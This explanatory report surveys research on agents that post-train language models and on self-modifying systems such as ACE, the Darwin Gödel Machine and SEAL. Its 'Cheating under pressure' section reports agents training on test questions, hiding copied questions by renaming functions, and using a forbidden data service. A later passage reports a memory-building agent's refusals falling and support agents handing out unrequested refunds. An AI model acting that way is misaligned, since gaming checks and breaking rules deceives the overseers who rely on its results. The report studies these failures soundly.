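Results also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 on BFCL in March with a standard deviation of 50.8, so its attempts at the same job ranged from very good to useless. A company that relied on such an agent would need to run it several times and have a good way to choose among the results.

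### Twenty-eight specialists

Models trained by agents have beaten the official versions on some tests. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on BFCL, a test of tool use, while Google's own version scores 67. An agent also got SmolLM3-3B to 91 per cent on BFCL, compared with 84 for Hugging Face's version, which the company had specifically trained to use tools. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma scored 33 per cent and Google's scored 31. The agents had ten processor hours, while official post-training typically takes thousands.

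But the official scores come from four models that were each tested on all seven tests, while an agent's overall score comes from 28 models, each tested only on the test it was trained for. Rank and colleagues point out that ten hours of training on tool calls makes a model more specialised. The benchmark doesn't measure how much worse that model has become at other tasks.

Someone building a general assistant has to improve many abilities together and notice when training for one harms another. If an agent trains the shop's assistant until it fills in every refund form correctly, the assistant may also become rude or lose the ability to reply in Spanish, and its refund score would still be perfect. This is why the Olmo team tested combinations of datasets as well as each one separately. A benchmark could test agents on this by giving them one model to train for all seven tests, then scoring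 it on an eighth that they didn't know about.

### Staying with the first plan

In March, every agent mainly trained the model on worked examples. Only the Claude agents also tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33 per cent of its jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. Agents often wrote several versions of their training program for one job, sometimes ten, but they mostly changed the data and settings.

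*TrainExplorer* calls this habit "strategy lock-in" and measures how often an agent changed its data source or training objective from one training run to the next. Claude Code did so 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for the paper's own system, TrainExplorer.

TrainExplorer first searches a library of more than 300 research papers for methods that might suit the job. Three agents then work in a loop. One proposes a change, another writes the code and starts the training, and the third compares the new model with the one it came from. Each round changes only one part of the process.

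Suppose an agent adds step-by-step reasoning to its training examples and, in the same run, packs short examples together to save time. The score rises by two points. Both changes may have helped, or the reasoning may have added five points and the packing taken away three. In the second case, testing the changes separately would let the agent keep the reasoning and drop the packing. But separate tests take two runs instead of one, which is a lot of time under a ten-hour limit, and they can miss two changes that only work together.

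Giving the system a library and limiting it to one change at a time both seem to help. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the library and 34.2 when it could change several things at once. This doesn't quite show that lock-in was the problem, since removing the library also removes a lot of useful information. An agent that read the papers and then stuck with the best method in them might have done nearly as well.

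Another weakness is that agents can test every candidate model on the benchmark itself and submit the one with the highest score. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. If an agent trains ten equally good models, each with a 10 per cent chance of getting any question right, the highest score among them will average about 19 per cent. *TrainExplorer* reduces this problem by testing the chosen model three more times and reporting the average. That removes much of the luck in the answers, but a model that happens to suit those 30 questions keeps its advantage.

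### Choosing the training data

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CurationBench, which tests agents on one part of the engineers' work, curating training data. The model, the training method and the tests are fixed, so the agent can change only the data. In the main task, the agent had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After each choice, a program checked the chosen data for test questions, trained the model on it and reported the model's scores. The agent had ten rounds to improve its selection.

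The model averaged 28.8 on eight tests before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. These are the results with 10,000 examples:

| How the examples were chosen | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.9 | 37% |
| ARDS, a published method | 33.2 | 53% |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 | 54% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |

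The agents got these results without special instructions about choosing data. They caused fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds, and none seriously disrupted a session.

Their research was less impressive. In one session, Claude Code began with a balanced mixture of image sources, which scored 33.06. It spent most of the next nine rounds adjusting the proportions and finished at 33.74. Some of these steps were too small to mean much. The last improvement was 0.04 points, while random selections typically differed from their average by about 0.3. Across all its sessions, Claude Code tried a new kind of strategy in only 27 per cent of rounds and made a small change with little reason behind it in 47 per cent. However, these percentages rely on labels that Opus 4.7 assigned to its own work.

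Kang and colleagues then gave the agent more guidance. A list of possible strategies led it to try new kinds more often, and summaries of research papers improved its reasons, but neither raised its best score. The agent tended to describe a sophisticated idea and then carry out the simplest version of it, such as another change in proportions.

Stricter rules changed what the agent did. When it had to base every round on a published method and adapt that method to the task, it tried something new in 67 per cent of rounds. In its best session, it looked for examples that the model predicted badly, on the theory that the model would learn the most from them. It then removed the worst, which were probably bad data. This selection scored 34.9, higher than ICONS achieved with ten times as much data.

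That was the best of three sessions under this rule, though. The three ranged from 32.6 to 34.9 and averaged 34.0, compared with 33.7 without any guidance. A difference of 0.3 between such small samples could easily be chance. Another strict rule required the agent to support each change with evidence from earlier results. The agent followed it, but its changes all stayed in the same small area, and its average fell to 32.9.

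Giving the agent more time was a simpler way to improve results. Average scores were still rising after 50 rounds, so a company that has run out of new data could use its computing power to search its existing data for longer, with little extra work for its engineers.

### Teaching a model to train models

Agents can also get better at this work through training. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of practice jobs similar to those in PostTrainBench. An automated process searched three years of conference papers and a library of existing tests, found 547 candidates, and turned 281 of them into working jobs. Strong models then attempted these jobs, and the researchers trained weaker models on records of the strong models' best sessions.

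After this training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the weaker models, rose from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench, and a smaller model with nine billion weights rose from 7.7 to 16.5. Much of the gain came from finishing more of the jobs. Before the training, the larger model completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 jobs and beat the base model's score in 11. Afterwards, it completed at least one in all 28 and beat the base model's score in 26.

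The choice of sessions mattered a great deal. Gao and colleagues removed sessions in which the agent worked badly, for example by changing settings repeatedly without looking at what had gone wrong, and sessions in which the trained model didn't improve. With both filters, the resulting agent scored 53.3 on a shorter version of the benchmark, where 0 means no better than the base models and 100 means as good as the official ones. It scored 30.7 with only the first filter and 26.1 with only the second. Each filter removes poor examples that the other misses, since a careful session can still fail and a careless one can succeed by luck.

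An agent trained this way can learn only what the stronger models already do well. Those models rarely made progress on difficult mathematics, so few of their math sessions passed the filters, and the trained agent remained weak on AIME. Using a bigger model as a teacher helps on the writing test, but the agent never learned to do this because none of the sessions included it.

Gao and colleagues made the test somewhat easier by downloading useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had found, so the agents had less searching to do than an engineer would. This doesn't explain the gain from 13.1 to 30.0, because they did it for every model they tested themselves. The trained agent improved only small models, and nobody has yet used it to train a better version of itself.

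### How much the harness contributes

A benchmark score belongs to a model and its harness together. Combining results from these papers gives some idea of how much each contributes:

| Model | Score with one harness | Score with another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 7.7 (OpenCode) | 19.7 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3 (OpenCode) | 17.1 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 (Codex) | 26.9 (AutoTrainess) |
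| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 (Codex) | 27.8 (AutoTrainess) |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.7 (Claude Code) | 39.0 (TrainExplorer) |

OpenCode is a general harness that works with many companies' models. Codex is OpenAI's own harness and Claude Code is Anthropic's, though Claude Code can also run other companies' models, such as GLM-5.2. AutoTrainess adds explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training and testing.

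GPT-5.4 gained almost eight points from those procedures, but GPT-5.5 gained less than one, perhaps because the newer model could already organise the work without them. GLM-5.2 also did no better with AutoTrainess, scoring 29.5 in the tests by Gao and colleagues. Yet it gained more than seven points from TrainExplorer, which supplies research papers and a way of comparing methods. So a strong model may not need instructions on good practice, but it may still benefit from a harness that makes it consider other approaches.

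This is tentative, because the papers used different processors and prepared the data differently, but it fits what Kang and colleagues found when they made agents adapt published methods. If it is right, engineers can expect to delete some of their instructions with each new model, though they would still have to find out which ones. People designed all the harnesses in this table, although some agents can now revise their own.

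### Cheating under pressure

Agents also raised their scores in ways the rules forbade. In one set of runs, the judge found 23 cases of agents using forbidden data, spread across five agents. Some had trained directly on the test questions. Others had copied questions into their own programs and labelled them as new examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures, submitted the official model, and said so in a note in its code.

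Some cases were less clear. The public copy of the BFCL test stores its questions under the name "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them for training, possibly because of the label. In another run, the same model wrote after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data. After several more hours of failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window by then. A program can enforce this rule by blocking the service.

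Opus 4.6 had both the highest score in March and the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues' own results give only mixed support to their conclusion that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations, while MiniMax M2.5, one of the weakest agents, openly trained on the test questions. The judge can also make mistakes, and is presumably more likely to miss skilful cheating.

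CurationBench rejects data that overlaps with the test before training starts. This is easier when data is the only thing an agent can change. A company could do the equivalent by keeping the final test somewhere the agent can't read it. PostTrainBench's agents had to be able to run the test, so they could usually see the questions too.

A system that maintains itself risks damaging the measure it relies on. If the agent maintaining the shop's assistant trained it on the answers to the nightly test, the assistant would pass every night, even when the test should have detected a problem.

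### Diagnosis, repair and proof

Besides training new models, engineers have to fix systems that are already running. This requires three separate things: a diagnosis, which identifies the cause of a fault; a repair, which makes the fault go away; and proof, which is evidence that the repair is what made the fault go away and that it won't come back.

Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. When Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug behind Claude Code's lost reasoning, that diagnosed the problem but didn't fix it. Going back to an earlier version often fixes a problem without anyone knowing its cause.

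The training benchmarks contain small examples of the same work. In 23 of 100 practice sessions, agents produced a model that kept writing after it had answered a question, because they hadn't set up the special token that marks the end of an answer. After Gao and colleagues added instructions about this and other common mistakes, the fault appeared in 14 of another 100 sessions. Some agents never diagnosed it and kept trying different training recipes instead.

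Agents also made many attempts that didn't help. GPT-5.5 improved on what it already had in 21 per cent of the training runs it completed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest rate in that comparison, at 49 per cent. In a benchmark, a failed attempt only wastes time, since the agent can throw the model away. If an agent makes four failed repairs to the shop's live order system before one works, all four may affect customers.

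Proof takes longer than either of the other steps. Suppose a fault appears at random, on average once a day, and an agent changes something that might fix it. The chance of seeing no fault for t days even if the change did nothing is

P(no fault) = e^(−t).

If an unfixed fault appears at random, once a day on average, the chance that it stays quiet is 37 per cent over one day and 5 per cent over three. If it appears once a fortnight on average, it takes six weeks for that chance to fall to 5 per cent. An engineer or agent who understands the cause can often avoid the wait by reproducing the fault deliberately, so it is worth diagnosing a fault even after it seems to have gone.

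Some faults also disappear without help, as some of Microsoft's incidents did, so an agent that restarted something irrelevant each time would appear to have repaired some of them. To find out whether an agent's repairs work, a benchmark would have to compare the repaired system with an identical copy that had the same fault and was left alone.

A system can run for a long time without errors and still have a hidden bug. Anthropic's workaround for dropped tokens stopped the errors but hid a second bug, so a benchmark that ended when the errors stopped would have counted the workaround as a complete success.

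Eshun and colleagues' untested design for self-repairing data pipelines covers diagnosis and repair, and the commercial products they compared also include an approval step. But a person who approves a repair beforehand can only judge whether it looks reasonable. Showing that the repair kept working would require a later check.

### What the tests decide for the agent

The training benchmarks give an agent three things that an engineer often has to work out:

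| | Goal | Score | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Improve one model on one test | The test's own result | Ten hours |
| CurationBench, main task | Choose 10,000 examples to train one model | Average of eight tests | Ten rounds |
| RSI-Dojo's practice jobs | Improve a model on one of 281 tasks | The task's own measure | Five hours |

PostTrainBench tells its agents to "NEVER ask the user for feedback." This makes the results easier to compare, but it prevents agents from asking for clarification when the goal is unclear, as a good engineer would.

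The agents can choose to stop before their time runs out, and in March they often stopped too soon. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished after two or three of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to get better results. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth. If an agent stops while its score is still rising, it has misjudged either what more work could achieve or how good the result needs to be.

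The process that built RSI-Dojo comes closest to setting its own goals, since it found hundreds of tasks and turned them into jobs without a person writing each one. But researchers had already written the tests it found, and Gao and colleagues chose which tasks to keep. For example, they dropped any task on which GPT-5-mini didn't beat a much smaller model by at least ten percentage points.

Work at the shop often starts with much less than a benchmark provides. The manager says customers have seemed annoyed lately, and someone has to find out whether this is true, decide what to measure, and judge when the assistant is good enough. No test required the Olmo team to look for an overused character in their chat data, and an agent working only to raise a benchmark score would have had no reason to limit that character unless its overuse lowered the score.

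## Experiments with systems that rewrite their instructions, code or weights

In PostTrainBench, an agent trains another model but does not change itself. Researchers have also built systems that change themselves by editing their own notes and instructions, the code around their model, or the model's weights. These are laboratory experiments, unlike Cursor's live updates to Composer, but the systems control more of what changes. Engineers designed the training procedure that updates Composer's weights, while some of these systems write their own training examples or redesign their own tools.

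### Notes that grow entry by entry

The simplest thing for a system to change is the text its model reads before each task. It could ask the model to rewrite all its notes after every attempt, but this can make the system much less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent does tasks such as handling email by writing code. After 60 rounds of rewriting, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. In the next round, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no notes.

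Their own method, ACE, keeps the notes as a playbook of separate entries. Each entry has an identifying number and counters that record how often it helped or did harm. ACE repeats three steps:

1. **Generate.** The model attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. **Reflect.** The model goes over the record of the attempt, in up to five rounds, and draws lessons from what worked and what failed.
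3. **Curate.** The model turns those lessons into a few short entries. An ordinary program adds them to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

If the shop's assistant worked this way, it might record in one entry that a courier's tracking page runs two hours late. When it later learned something about refunds, it would add another entry and leave the first unchanged.

DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 per cent on AppWorld without a playbook and 59.4 per cent with one. GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, raised the average only to 46.4 per cent. Most of ACE's gain came from small edits. In a separate comparison on AppWorld's normal test tasks, the average was 53.3 per cent without ACE, 56.9 per cent when ACE rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3 per cent when ACE edited single entries.

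ACE needs reliable feedback. On AppWorld, it scored 57.2 per cent even without seeing the correct answers while it learned, because it could use whether its code ran as feedback. Labelling items in financial documents gives no such signal, since a wrong label looks much like a right one. When ACE learned as it worked through that test, accuracy rose from 70.7 to 76.7 per cent if it saw the correct answers after answering, but fell to 67.3 per cent without them.

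ACE can tolerate some bad lessons, though. In another test on the same documents, the researchers added harmful lessons. Adding one every five steps lowered accuracy only from 78.3 to 76.1 per cent, but adding one at every step lowered it to 66.7 per cent, below the score without ACE.

Building the AppWorld playbook took about 2.6 hours, compared with 15 hours for GEPA. But the playbook more than doubled the text the model had to read during tasks. Suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed, which offsets much of the added cost.

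ACE's three steps never change. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a successor, also lets an agent revise the procedure for writing the notes. The method trained 13.6 times as fast as ACE and reached a higher accuracy on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. It also learned to adjust the length of the notes to the task, from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

### An archive of agents that edit their own code

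A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system, the DGM, starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

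1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked, and having many children makes it less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents attempt another 140.
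4. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

A simplified version of the selection rule divides an agent's score by its number of children plus one. An agent that solves 40 per cent of tasks and has four children gets 0.40 / 5 = 0.08, while one that solves 30 per cent and has one child gets 0.30 / 2 = 0.15. The weaker agent is almost twice as likely to be the next parent, because the DGM has explored it less.

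After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the whole gain came from the code around the model. The system had added tools to view part of a file and replace a single passage. It had also changed its code to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

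On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used to compare agents. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of the gain therefore carried over to the full benchmark, but some of it came from choosing an agent that happened to suit the 50 tasks.

The archive mattered because progress wasn't steady. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A version of the DGM that always built on its latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. A version in which the original agent wrote all the changes also did worse, which suggests that the agents were getting better at improving themselves.

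The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. This is encouraging for a company that has to change models, but today's coding agents usually start with tools like these, so fewer easy gains are left. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the system chooses parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system evaluates an agent by all the agents descended from it. This could help it find agents that are mediocre at the tasks but good starting points for improvement.

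### Editing the part that makes the edits

The DGM has a fixed step, written by its designers, that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve next. It can still get better at improving itself, because its tests and its self-editing both require coding skill. This wouldn't work for every task, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

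*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program. The agent can edit all of that program, including the rule for making improvements. The rest of the loop is like the DGM's.

This brought no advantage on Polyglot, where hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark, roughly as much as the DGM. Hyperagents did better than the DGM on other kinds of task. When agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, the original DGM had a median score of zero, a DGM that people had adapted for the task scored 59 per cent, and hyperagents scored 71 per cent. In another task, agents had to write a reward for training a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. The robot almost always learned to jump when trained with the hyperagents'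 rewards, but often learned only to stand tall with those from the adapted DGM.

The first agent scored zero on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format. With two possible answers, always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time, so much of the rise to 71 per cent came from learning to use the right format. The lead over the adapted DGM was too small to be statistically significant. The better-supported finding is that hyperagents could work without people adapting the system to each task.

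The researchers then tested whether a hyperagent had learned anything general about improvement. They took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robot rewards and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The part of each hyperagent that makes changes stayed fixed during this test.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
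|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The part that does the task | 10 points |
| The part that makes changes | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the system that makes changes. This part had acquired a program for tracking scores and a memory for storing its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that an agent was now accepting 94 per cent of papers because the previous change had over-corrected for harshness.

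However, when hyperagents had 200 rounds and could keep editing everything, those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent and those with earlier experience reached 64 per cent, again not a significant difference. Earlier experience gave them a head start, but it hasn't been shown to raise the level they eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

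In these experiments, a hyperagent could change how it looked for improvements, but it couldn't change the rule for choosing parents or the tests that scored them.

### Self-Harness and its acceptance rule

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, tried a more limited kind of self-editing, in which the model edits only its own harness. The system runs the model on a set of tasks and groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system tests these edits on two groups of tasks, and the model has seen summaries of its failures on one group but nothing from the other.

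If Δ_seen and Δ_unseen are the changes in the number of tasks passed, the system accepts an edit only when

Δ_seen ≥ 0, Δ_unseen ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

It combines the accepted edits and starts again. The overall pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9% | 46.0 → 52.5% | 48.6 → 58.9% |
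| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7% | 19.5 → 41.5% | 22.5 → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0% | 52.0 → 55.5% | 44.4 → 85.0% |

The edits addressed each model's own failures. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, MiniMax M2.5 kept exploring without producing the required file. Its new harness included instructions to create a first version early and to change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5 had once written a required file, run into errors while editing it, and deleted it. Its new harness included instructions to recreate missing files and never to repeat a failed command unchanged.

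The system used the unseen tasks to decide which edits to keep, so they were not a clean test. If an edit has no effect and each group's score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the edit has a one-in-four chance of passing both checks, ignoring ties. If it passes, its scores will make it look better than it is. This could easily explain the smallest gain on unseen tasks, GLM-5's rise from 48.5 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which is one more success in 66 attempts. It can't explain GLM-5's rise from 41.1 to 77.8 per cent on AppWorld's unseen tasks. A third group of tasks, kept back until the end, would have given a fairer measure of all nine gains.

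The starting harness was also deliberately bare, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would add to one that engineers had spent months improving. Gao and colleagues mention two newer benchmarks for the ability to improve a harness. One of them, Evo-Bench, is meant to separate this skill from the model's general ability.

Self-Harness can't edit its own loop or acceptance rule. But the model proposes edits while running under its current harness, so an edit meant to help with tasks might also affect the edits it proposes later.

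### A model that writes its own lessons

Changing weights takes training, and training takes examples. In SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed at MIT, the model writes its own examples and learns which kinds teach it best. SEAL has one loop inside another. The inner loop teaches the model a passage of text:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
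2. A copy of the model trains on that list, adjusting a small set of added weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.

In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each passage. The system finds the list that produced the best answers and trains the model to write more lists like it. The reward therefore depends on how well the model answers after training on a list.

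The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on passages from Wikipedia:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
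| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL's training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing it could use later. Adding restatements of the content helped a lot, and SEAL's training helped further. But the gain from that training fell from 7.3 points with one passage to 2.8 with 200, and the 200-passage test is closer to the situation of a company that wants to teach a model a whole manual.

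SEAL can also choose training settings, such as how to vary the examples and how fast to learn. On visual puzzles, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20 per cent before it had practised choosing. But the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because a model of that size could solve them with the right settings.

Testing each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to train and test a model. Two rounds, each with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage, require 500 tests, which take about four to six hours if run one after another. A similar search with a model hundreds of times larger would take far more computation.

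People wrote the prompt that told SEAL what kind of notes to make. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write that prompt too. Its best result was 45.1 per cent, while a simple human prompt to rewrite the passage in a few different ways reached 50.3 per cent. The model's prompts soon became very similar. Showing it the best and worst earlier prompts helped for a while but also made new ones converge faster. The DGM avoids some of this convergence by favouring agents in its archive that have few children. Cheong and colleagues suggest that their system may need a similar push towards novelty.

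SEAL also throws away the copy's new weights after each trial, so what the copy learned about the passage is lost and only the skill of writing notes accumulates. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (November 2026), the model writes a program that alters its weights directly, without the usual training procedure, and the altered model then writes the next program. This comes closer to a system whose weights improve the process that changes them, though which edits it keeps still depends on separate data.

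### Forgetting old lessons and failing to learn new ones

When Zweiger and colleagues kept the new weights and taught the model one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Its performance didn't collapse, even though they had included nothing to prevent the forgetting.

A model with two weights shows why this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Training it to output 1 for the input (1, 1) raises both weights to 0.5. Then training it to output 0 for the input (1, 0) lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the model now outputs 0.5 for the first input instead of 1. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 would give the correct output for both inputs, but training on the second input alone doesn't reach those weights.

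One way to reduce forgetting of earlier tasks is to mix old examples with the new ones during training. Other methods limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or penalise updates that make old answers worse. Designers can also put each lesson into a small add-on module and leave the main weights alone. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that such modules are increasingly common in research on robots that learn after release. It also notes that some forgetting is necessary in a changing world. For example, a shop's assistant should forget an old rule that gave customers 30 days to return a jumper, and a method that protects every old answer would make that harder.

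A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which is a problem even if it doesn't need to remember old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. In one test, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. Over time, many of the network's units stopped responding to anything, its weights grew large, and its remaining units became less varied.

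Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how useful each unit is. It periodically resets a few of the least useful ones to random starting values and sets their outgoing connections to zero, so that the reset units don't disturb what the network already does. With this change, the networks kept learning throughout the experiments.

Later work found other remedies and some limits to this one. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the causes of plasticity loss in neural networks*, traced the problem to several separate causes. They got good results by combining two common techniques, one that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale and one that keeps weights small. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, found that resetting single weights worked in more cases than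 resetting whole units, especially in small networks and in those that use the signal-scaling technique.

Large language models usually use both techniques already, so they may be less vulnerable than Dohare and colleagues' networks, but they can still have similar problems. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small Olmo model. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 per cent worse after post-training than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Neither result shows what would happen to a large assistant that updated its weights every day for years.

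### When a system learns from itself

Training a model on data it generated can make it worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare content and later produced nonsense. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

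Rare content disappears first because a sample can miss it. Suppose one message in a thousand at the shop is about a dangerous product, and a model generates 1,000 messages to train its successor. The chance that none of them is about a dangerous product is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the successor will have no such messages to learn from, and neither will any model that trains only on the successor's output.

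The effect depends on replacing the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of it in each generation, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it, and their models didn't collapse. They proved that in linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's output replaces the data, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error if the data accumulates.

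SEAL has two further protections. Its notes are based on a passage that somebody else wrote, and it learns only from notes that lead to right answers. A shop would have neither protection if it trained its assistant on the assistant's own replies without checking whether they were right.

Experience can make an agent less safe even when its weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent that kept a memory of its past work. It refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests before it built up this memory and 54.4 per cent afterwards. Nobody had attacked it or put harmful material into its memory. The most likely explanation is that a long record of successful tasks made it more willing to carry out the next one. The researchers also describe customer-service agents that learned from their records that refunds earn good ratings, and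 began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one.

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules restored some, but not all, of the refusals. Shao and colleagues suggest giving agents that train on their own data further safety training afterwards. For agents that write their own tools, they suggest an automatic safety check before each tool is used.

### What each kind of change costs, and how to undo it

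| | Notes and instructions | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one change | A few calls to the model | Writing the code and running a set of tests | A training run, then tests |
| Undoing it | Delete the entry | Restore the old version, unless later code depends on the change | Restore a saved copy or detach a module |
| Inspecting it | Anyone can read it | A programmer can read it | Only indirectly, by testing the model |
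| Persistence | Until someone removes it, but it works only when the model reads it | Until someone changes it, on every task that uses it | In every answer, until later training overwrites it or a new model replaces it |

Notes are the obvious place for the shop to start, because if the assistant learns something false about a courier, the manager can find the entry and delete it. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge held in weights as hard to audit or update precisely. Restoring an old copy of the weights removes the mistake, but also everything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved.

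Notes are easier to read than weights, but reading them may not reveal the danger. Each record in the coding agent's memory could look harmless even though the whole collection made the agent less likely to refuse, so someone checking the records one by one could approve them all.

Updating the weights is worth the extra resources when a lesson is too hard to put into words or too large for the context window. A robot can't keep its balance by reading notes, and a model that has to recall thousands of facts at once may run out of room.

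### Who wrote the exam

| System | Does the rule for making improvements change? | What decided which changes survived |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | No | The model's own judgement, guided by correct answers or by whether its code ran |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Partly: agents get better at editing, but the step that directs them is fixed | Published coding tests and the researchers' selection rule |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Published tests, past human decisions, a robot simulator and the researchers' selection rule |
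| Self-Harness | Only indirectly, through the harness | Published tests and the researchers' acceptance rule |
| SEAL | Partly: the model learns to write better notes, but the training method is fixed | Questions that people wrote about each passage |

ACE comes closest to judging its own changes, because it adds entries without testing whether each one raises its score. It is also the system that got worse when nobody supplied correct answers. The other systems relied at every step on an outside test that the researchers had chosen.

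Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions about a passage while it can still see the text. That would let SEAL learn from documents that come without questions, which is nearly all of them. But a model that misread the passage could write questions based on the same mistake and earn the reward for learning it. It might also write easy questions, since these would earn the reward more often.

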